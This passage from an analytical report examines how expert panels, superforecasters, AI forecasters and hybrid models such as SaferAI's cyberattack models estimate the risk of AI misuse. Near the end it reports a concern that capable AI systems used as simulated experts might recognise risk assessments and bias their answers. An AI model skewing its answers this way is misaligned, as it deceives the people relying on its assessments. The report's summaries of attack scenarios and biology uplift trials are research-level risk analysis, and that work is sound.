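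These losses include crime committed without AI, so the forecasts don't answer the bank's question about AI-assisted fraud. The difference between the rows estimates what faster progress would add, but it excludes the losses that AI already causes. The forecasts' great advantage over the other panels' numbers is that the first of them can be checked against the FBI's next annual report.

LEAP also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance of one by then. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate use of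 AI as a weapon.

LEAP's 16% fits badly with the MIT study, in which Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone over a similar period. The MIT study's threshold was a million deaths, while LEAP's was 50 and included accidents, so LEAP's event ought to be more likely. The MIT study's wider list of harms explains some of the gap. Its use of averages may also contribute, because a few very high answers can pull up an average, while LEAP reports medians. Saeri and colleagues also had people rate their own specialities, where they may have been more worried than others would be.

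### How far the answers vary

In the LEAP report, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half. Recruiting more experts would make the panel's median more precise, but it would not reduce the disagreement or each expert's uncertainty.

Experts disagree most about the most extreme events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds. The question covers more than misuse, but the result shows that months of argument, which Delphi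 studies rely on in a milder form, don't always lead to agreement.

The wording of a question can affect the answer more than the choice of respondents. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 5%. It then showed the same people examples such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Bouchard (2025) highlights this result in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Both formats influence the answers, since a percentage box encourages whole numbers and a list of rare accidents encourages very small ones.

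An institute employee, commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought this effect was smaller for the tournament's participants than for the public, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but it is one employee's opinion, and the size of the effect had surprised the institute's own staff. Wording can affect experts' answers too. Bouchard cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for full automation differed by 69 years depending on whether the question mentioned "tasks" or "occupations". One of LEAP's researchers replied that the two words can reasonably mean different things.

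In its first wave, LEAP asked experts what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, shows why the two differ. An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to call progress rapid if it is and 20% to do so if it isn't. That expert's expected share of the panel would be 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, well above 23%.

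The institute corrected its report but defended the question, arguing that a forecast of the panel's vote can be scored in 2030, while people may never agree on whether progress was rapid. One of its researchers added that the problem had no large effect on the report's five main findings because several pieces of evidence supported each one. Both points are fair, but at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, so it is unclear what the 23% measures. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding a second question that can be scored.

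### The case for panels

Expert judgment may be the only evidence available for a new or very rare kind of misuse. A government that has to decide this year whether to require DNA screening can't wait for a base rate. If it does nothing, it is still relying on an estimate, though nobody has written it down.

Panels can also answer questions that no past record covers. Williams and colleagues asked experts how the risk would change if AI reached a certain ability, and again if safeguards were in place. Experts' written reasons show which premises their estimates depend on, so a reader who rejects a premise can discount those estimates. In LEAP's ninth wave, for example, some forecasters doubted that a catastrophe would reach the threshold of 10% of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

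Averaging experts' judgments also helps. The average judgment of Goldberg's 29 psychologists was more accurate than that of the typical psychologist alone. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) adds that progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over long periods, which gives experts a pattern to work from. This supports forecasts of what AI will be able to do more than forecasts of what criminals will do with it. Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. The biological risk panel was large for its field, but nearly everyone on it erred in the same direction about when AI would match the virologists.

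### Whether the probabilities mean anything

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that some of these numbers should play no part in government decisions. Their target is the probability of human extinction from AI, but much of what they say applies to mass-casualty misuse as well. A forecaster, they say, can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways:

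- **From past cases.** Insurers can do this for car accidents, but no set of past events resembles extinction by AI.
- **From a theory.** Astronomers can work out the risk from large asteroids, because the frequency of small impacts and the physics of large ones are known. No comparable theory exists for technology and politics.
- **From personal judgment.** This is what remains, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

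Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record on questions such as elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and that ordinary scoring can't detect people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The first always reports it, and the second does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

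These figures are so high because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects each of them separately. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either score. About 1,000 of those would be about events with a true chance below 1%, of which about five would happen and the second forecaster would have predicted ten. A tournament made up only of such rare events would therefore need about 1,000 questions. That is easy for software flaws, since EPSS scores more than 300,000 of them, but not feasible for biological attacks. The objection is therefore weak for common kinds of misuse, where a panel's exaggeration would soon show, and very strong for the rarest.

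Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. Saeri and colleagues concede that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually concerned. But the bias need not be large in every panel. In the biological risk study, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers, although their professional interests differ.

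Forecasting researchers and practitioners have several replies to their critics. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus who used to work at the Forecasting Research Institute, points out that the critics make forecasts too. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is a claim about probability without a number. Another reply is that numbers can be compared and revised, whereas words such as "negligible" mean different things to different readers.

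The same article gives Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while some news outlets were still saying Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example supports forecasting, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that it works in geopolitics, where there are past wars to compare and answers arrive within months.

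*Long range subjective probability* is more relevant to the dispute. It scores forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about changes to national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, some of which could not be checked until 2022. These subjects change slowly and have known causes, so they are easier to forecast than AI misuse. The paper still shows that long-range forecasts can be tested if someone records them.

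A further reply is that doubts about an estimate don't make the risk small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability of an event X, given an argument A, is

P(X) = P(X | A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X | A flawed) × P(A flawed)

Suppose an analyst argues that a certain kind of AI-assisted attack has a one in a million chance of success. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and the attack would have a 1% chance of success in that case, this adds ten in a million to the risk. Nearly all of the risk then comes from the possibility that the analyst is wrong, which is a reason to distrust very low estimates in particular. Narayanan and Kapoor correctly object that no model can supply the chance that the model itself is wrong, so the added risk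 must be a guess, but leaving it out amounts to guessing that it is zero.

How a government should respond to the panel's estimates depends largely on the cost of the policy. Narayanan and Kapoor favour measures that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates. In the influenza scenario, the panel estimated that safeguards would lower the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points, preventing at least 850 expected deaths a year. If the experts overestimated the effect tenfold, the safeguards would still prevent at least 85. Screening DNA orders may well be worth its cost at either figure. A ban on releasing the weights of capable models would impose large costs on researchers and companies that rely on them, so the case for it depends much more on whether the panel's estimate is roughly right.

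## How expert forecasts scored when the outcome became known

Most panel estimates of AI misuse concern years that haven't arrived, so nobody can score them yet. But researchers have scored other forecasts by the same kinds of people. Between 1984 and 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected and scored 28,000 predictions from 284 political experts. As Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, an expert would typically split ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election.

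Tetlock reports in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that the experts were often barely more accurate than chance and usually lost to simple rules that extrapolated from the past. Statistical models fitted to past data beat the experts by a much wider margin than the simple rules did, according to Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Experts who reasoned from one big theory did worse than more eclectic thinkers, especially on long-term questions in their own speciality.

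Tetlock's later work was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015, he and Barbara Mellers led a team in a forecasting tournament launched by a research agency of the American intelligence services. The tournament drew more than a million forecasts on about 500 questions. Simple training improved people's Brier scores, and the best forecasters, called superforecasters, stayed accurate over time and across subjects. Forecasting skill therefore exists, at least for questions that are resolved within a few years.

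### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. Those 38 questions covered AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

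Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, small enough to be due to chance. Both experts and superforecasters were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public.

The institute also scored two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

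The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that predicts no change scores perfectly on these questions, but it would miss a first AI-assisted epidemic. For quantities that already have a record, such as fraud losses, the result is a good reason to start from the trend. LEAP's experts forecast that cybercrime losses in 2031 will be below the trend, and the tournament gives no reason to assume they are right.

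Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

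These four misses happened largely because language models improved faster than expected, so they are closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect optimism about their own field as much as knowledge of it.

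Forecasters' accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of long-term risk. The scores therefore can't show whether the AI experts or the superforecasters gave the better estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI.

### Test scores, revenue and risk ratings

An earlier experiment found the same underestimation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes how Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress the most. By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

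Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a group that one might expect to overestimate progress. The AI Digest, an online publication, surveyed 421 people about AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question about 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
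| Score on Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Score on OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two other tests and somewhat too high on a fifth, which measures how well models fix software bugs. A rule that predicts no change would have done worse than the median forecaster on all five tests and on revenue, and better only on public concern. So the no-change rule, which held up well in the tournament, is a poor guide to anything that grows as fast as AI has.

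The hacking test is the most relevant to misuse. Some respondents expected low scores partly because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high ones, which might attract scrutiny. They were forecasting what companies would report as well as what models could do.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 someone would have scored by answering 50% every time. This result rests on only three questions, and the ratings are OpenAI's opinion of what its models could help someone do.

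### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025 to measure how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Seventy-seven could use the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the web. Everyone had a stocked laboratory and up to 39 four-hour sessions, but no instructions beyond the goal of each task.

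The main measure was how many people finished three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus not known to cause disease. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the web-only group (6.6%) did so.

AI seemed to help more with the smaller steps. In the AI group 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, more of its members reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight because they chose the analysis after low completion rates had weakened the one they planned.

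In the transcripts for the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials, and beginners couldn't always tell, which may explain why the help was limited. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many people would finish the core tasks.

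| | Web only | Web and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists were furthest off, but the groups were small and none of the differences between them was statistically significant. When the institute repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples.

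Chance is unlikely to explain why the forecasts for the AI group were too high. If the true success rate had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, four or fewer successes among 77 people would happen about 0.4% of the time. The forecast for the web-only group is easier to defend. With a true rate of 12%, five or fewer successes among 76 people would happen about 9% of the time. A forecast of 12% for both groups, assuming AI made no difference, would have missed the AI group's result by 7 percentage points instead of 22.

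The trial is less informative about uplift. The overall medians imply that AI would slightly more than double the success rate. The measured ratio between the groups was 0.79, with a 95% range of 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial doesn't rule out a doubling. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The virologists' forecasts look much better when judged on uplift. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, and the pooled analysis gives almost the same figure for the core tasks, though that estimate is very uncertain. Their main mistake was to underestimate how hard the work is for a beginner. Active Site made a similar mistake when it planned the trial, assuming that 19% of the web-only group and 40% of the AI group would finish.

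The institute had also asked for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's predictions. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. By the institute's own count, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, although the institute wrote in its summary that most forecasters had lowered theirs.

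The forecast for the AI group had been five times too high, yet the outbreak estimate fell by only a third. The small change is defensible because beginners working alone are only one possible cause of an outbreak, and the models available in 2028 should be better than those of mid-2025. The forecasters also adjusted their estimate modestly when the institute asked them to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group succeeded and 5% of the others. Their median estimate of the risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%, although the AI group's success rate was five times that of the others.

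In the first survey, the middle half of the outbreak estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so some of the agreement may come from conformity rather than the evidence.

### A question about state cyberattacks

Few scored questions concern actual misuse. One of them, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), covered attacks on critical infrastructure in a G20 country before 1 July 2026. It drew 327 forecasts from 67 people. The crowd's final probability was 4%, and the event did not happen.

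One outcome is weak evidence that the crowd was right. The 4% forecast was also the last one before the question closed, when there was hardly any time left for an attack. The forecasts from December 2025, when the question opened, would be a fairer test.

Scoring forecasts of AI misuse takes detailed rules. For this question, an attack counted only if credible reports described it as AI-enabled, a recognised body such as a government or a major security firm linked it to a state, and it disrupted services, for instance with a two-hour outage or losses above $1 million. Phishing emails written by a model were enough to make an attack AI-enabled, but someone had to notice and report AI's role. The question's background notes cite a survey in which half of the respondents at critical infrastructure organisations said they had faced an AI-powered attack in the past year. A "no" therefore means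 only that no publicly reported attack met all the conditions, and such an attack may still have taken place.

### AI systems as forecasters

An AI system can answer thousands of questions, so it builds up a record much faster than a panel can. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

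The gap between AI models and superforecasters has closed quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model at the time a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute's later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected parity for November 2026. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* recounts that in a LEAP survey published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. Those dates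 already look late, although the models have probably reached only parity so far.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. The human scores come from one round in July 2024, in which people worked mostly alone and hardly updated their answers. The AI systems also see the market price for many questions and may be copying it. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

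*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market prices they had been shown. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Without the price, the institute's own basic models scored 51.5 on a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 50. With the price, they scored 68.1, below the 70.9 they would have scored by repeating it. Many questions about AI misuse have no market price to copy.

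The forecasting site Metaculus avoids some of these problems by giving professionals and AI systems the same new questions and hiding the professionals' answers. In its spring 2026 tournament, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 1.25 points a question over 99 questions, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that it was 0.26 points by summer 2026. The best AI systems are therefore now about as good as the best people on ordinary short-term questions.

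Questions about misuse are often conditional. For example, a government may want to know how the risk would change if it required DNA screening. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems were markedly worse at conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year ago. Like people, they also underestimate AI progress. In summer 2026, Alexander writes, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI had solved one by November.

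### Correcting errors that point both ways

Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores and overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. An estimate of misuse depends on both judgments, so raising it to correct only the first error can make it less accurate.

Suppose an expert gives a 20% chance that AI will soon reach some dangerous ability, and thinks it would multiply the risk of an attack by five. The expected multiplier is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5, or 1.8. Now suppose the ability is in fact certain to arrive but multiplies the risk by only 1.4. The expert's two errors nearly cancel out, leaving 1.8 fairly close to the true 1.4. If an analyst corrects only the timing, the multiplier becomes 5, more than three times the true value. If the analyst corrects only the effect, it becomes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1.4, or about 1.1, which is too low.

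The 2025 biological risk panel forecast both timing and effect, and its timing forecasts were far too late. The Active Site trial gives reason to suspect that the panel overestimated the effect, but it doesn't measure by how much, because finishing laboratory tasks is only one part of carrying out an attack.

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, which is a practical result, so the errors don't divide neatly into test scores and practical results. They may tend to underestimate quantities that grow by a large factor every year and overestimate the effect of giving people a new tool. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters, on average, overestimate the effects of interventions in social science experiments. But climate technology doesn't fit this pattern easily, and one laboratory trial is not enough to establish the pattern.

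It is therefore safer to ask experts to estimate each step separately, and to correct their estimates only for steps where past forecasts have been checked against outcomes. The best forecasters may also differ between steps. Superforecasters came closest in the laboratory trial but were less accurate than the experts on AI test scores, so giving them extra weight at every step would improve one estimate and worsen the other.

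A correction for past errors can also go out of date. The machine learning researchers in Steinhardt's experiment improved within a year, so a correction based on their first forecasts would have been too large for their later ones. After seeing the Active Site results, the institute's forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They expected slow improvement in a field where forecasters have usually underestimated progress. If a repeat found a much higher rate, anyone who had lowered these forecasts because the 2025 trial showed less practical help from AI than predicted would have made them less accurate.

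## Risk models that combine past data with expert estimates

A hybrid model estimates each step of a misuse separately, using data for some steps and expert judgment for others. The most detailed hybrid models of AI misuse come from SaferAI, a research organisation that describes its approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used this approach to model nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

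### SaferAI's six steps

The first step is to choose scenarios. SaferAI sorts attacks by attacker, target and method, which can give 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues kept nine, after dropping rare and unrealistic ones, near-duplicates, and those in which they expected AI to make little difference. In one, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million breaks into a small or medium-sized firm through a flaw in a public web application, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

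The second step is to break each scenario into four factors that multiply together: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the loss from each success. The chance of success depends on a chain of steps, which Murray and colleagues take from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 tactics that attackers use, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it. If an attacker must succeed at every step, the model multiplies the steps' probabilities. If a step has two independent routes with probabilities A and B, and the attacker can try both, the chance of completing the step is A + B − AB, so routes that work 30% and 20% of the time give 44%.

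Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But experts may each picture a different way of carrying out a narrow step, and their combined estimates may then not describe any real attack. A detailed chain of steps also leaves out routes that an expert judging the attack as a whole would have allowed for.

The third step is to set a baseline, which is the risk when attackers get no real help from AI. The researchers estimate it from government and police reports, security companies' statistics and past cases. A cybersecurity expert reviews each model. This step also relies on judgment, because criminals rarely disclose how often their attacks fail.

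The fourth step is to choose indicators, which are measurable signs of what an AI system can do. SaferAI uses benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks, because they are inexpensive to repeat on each new system. Trials with human participants are more informative but go out of date quickly, and reports of AI incidents are too scarce. From 24 cybersecurity benchmarks, Murray and colleagues chose Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

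In the fifth step, experts translate test scores into uplift. They suppose that one benchmark task is the hardest an AI system can reliably do, and estimate, for example, the chance that a gang with full access to that system could write the malicious software the gang needs. Repeating this for about five tasks of rising difficulty gives a curve that relates test score to the risk factor. The experts follow the IDEA protocol. The ransomware model has ten factors and five tasks for each, so every expert must give 50 estimates, each with its own range, which can take a month of part-time work.

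The sixth step combines all the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a value at random for each input, multiplies the values, records the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of results above a given threshold is the estimated probability of exceeding it.

### A small simulation

Suppose an insurer wants to estimate next year's ransomware losses among the small firms it covers. In this invented example, each input has three equally likely values.

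| Input | Low | Middle | High | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 20 | 30 | Data: police records |
| Attempts per gang | 25 | 50 | 100 | Judgment: how far AI will speed gangs up |
| Chance of success | 1% | 2% | 6% | Judgment: how far AI will help them get in |
| Loss per success | $50,000 | $100,000 | $300,000 | Data: past claims |

One run might pick 30 gangs, 25 attempts, a 6% chance of success and a loss of $50,000, which gives $2.25 million. There are only 81 possible combinations, few enough to check by hand. Ten of them exceed $10 million, so a long simulation would exceed that amount in about 12% of runs. The average is $5.25 million, although multiplying the four middle values gives only $2 million, because the high values raise the average more than the low values reduce it.

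SaferAI's simulations use smooth curves instead of three values. They fit a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, to each probability, and a related curve, the PERT distribution, to each quantity. Each run uses only one expert's estimates, so if that expert is pessimistic about every factor, the run uses pessimistic estimates throughout.

Each run gives an average yearly loss for one set of inputs and leaves out random variation from year to year. Suppose every expert agrees that attackers succeed once every two years on average, and that each success costs $100 million. Every run then gives $50 million, so the simulation shows no chance of a loss above $60 million. But if successful attacks occur at random, the chance of at least one in a given year, and so of a loss of at least $100 million, is 1 − e^−0.5, or 39%.

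A second random draw, for the number of attacks that succeed, would fix this. SaferAI's researchers left it out to keep the models simple, but mention it as a possible extension. It would make little difference for frequent, small frauds, because chance variation nearly averages out over thousands of cases, but it is essential for rare, large losses.

### The nine cyberattack models

Murray and colleagues ran each model at three levels of AI capability: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and an AI system that can reliably do every task chosen from the two benchmarks. In October 2025, the best systems solved 55% of the tasks on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. The table compares expected yearly losses with the October 2025 AI to the baseline.

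| Attacker | Target | Method | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing emails, altered invoices | Higher (largest rise) |
| One to three criminals | Small organisations with valuable data | Bought passwords, data theft, extortion | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Small and medium-sized firms | Stealing passwords to sell | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Banks, shops, telecoms firms | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
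| Gang of about ten | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Large firms | Ransomware | Lower |
| Leading state hacking unit | Regional power company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Leading state hacking unit | Large power company | Sabotage | Higher |
| Top state hacking unit | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage | Lower |

Losses were higher still when the AI system could do all the benchmark tasks. AI systems have since come closer to that level, with the best Cybench score reaching 82% by the end of 2025.

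Murray and colleagues use logarithms to divide the increase among the four factors. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples their chance of success, losses rise eightfold. The extra attackers account for a third of the rise and the higher success rate for two thirds, because log 2 is a third of log 8. By this measure, the largest factor varied from model to model, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. AI didn't consistently favour either beginners or skilled attackers, and the models didn't clearly show that it would let ransomware gangs shift to larger firms.

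The two falls may be partly artificial. The experts in these models were AI systems prompted to answer as specialists. They predicted that the tools of 2025 would hinder skilled attackers. They also tended to replace the baseline's ranges, which had a long upper end, with narrower and more even ones. In the insurer's example, changing the possible success rates from 1%, 2% and 6% to 1%, 2% and 3% lowers the average from 3% to 2%, which cuts expected losses by a third even though the middle estimate stays at 2%.

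Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and put more trust in comparisons. An error that multiplies the baseline and the AI estimate by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between them. For example, if there are half as many gangs as the model assumes, both dollar figures are double what they should be, but the ratio is unaffected.

### Human experts and simulated ones

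Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine models, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight models, the researchers used only simulated experts. They gave a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, descriptions of five invented specialists and had it answer as each of them. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values. The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare the two groups directly.

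The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the quantities together makes these gaps much larger. If all three quantities in a model were 70% lower, the expected loss would be 37 times lower. In the ransomware model, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one.

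Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. Virologists and other forecasters greatly overestimated how many beginners with AI would succeed in the Active Site laboratory trial, which is a slight reason to favour the lower estimates, though that was one trial in another field.

The human answers also had problems. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard. A few very high estimates raised the group's average above the middle half of the range. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts reported more uncertainty when their estimates were far from the group's. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts were confident even when few others agreed with them.

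The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI system that could do a harder task, which makes no sense because such a system can by definition do the easier tasks too. The human experts became less certain as the imagined AI systems grew more capable, but the simulated experts did not. Asking the simulated experts for a second round of estimates made no real difference. All five come from one language model and probably share most of its mistakes, so averaging their answers should remove less error than averaging the answers of five people.

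Another objection is that the method uses AI to estimate how dangerous AI is. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raise it in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts. They worry that more capable systems may recognise when someone is using them to assess AI risk and bias their answers. They also expect policymakers to trust such estimates less than human ones, even if the simulated experts are equally accurate. The paper, co-written by SaferAI researchers, recommends keeping people involved and testing simulated experts more thoroughly, without ruling them out.

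Murray and colleagues argue for simulated experts mainly on practical grounds, because the nine models need thousands of estimates and few people know both AI and computer crime well. They add that simulated experts only have to match human ones to be useful. AI systems already match the best human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions, but no such record exists for the kind of estimates these models need.

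### GovAI's models of biological attacks and computer worms

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, has published two models that each estimate how a single dangerous AI ability would change the risk of misuse. One of them, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* by Luca Righetti, uses historical cases, expert estimates and base rates from comparable events to model the risk of a lone attacker starting an epidemic. Its starting estimate is a yearly probability of 0.15%, or about one such epidemic every 670 years.

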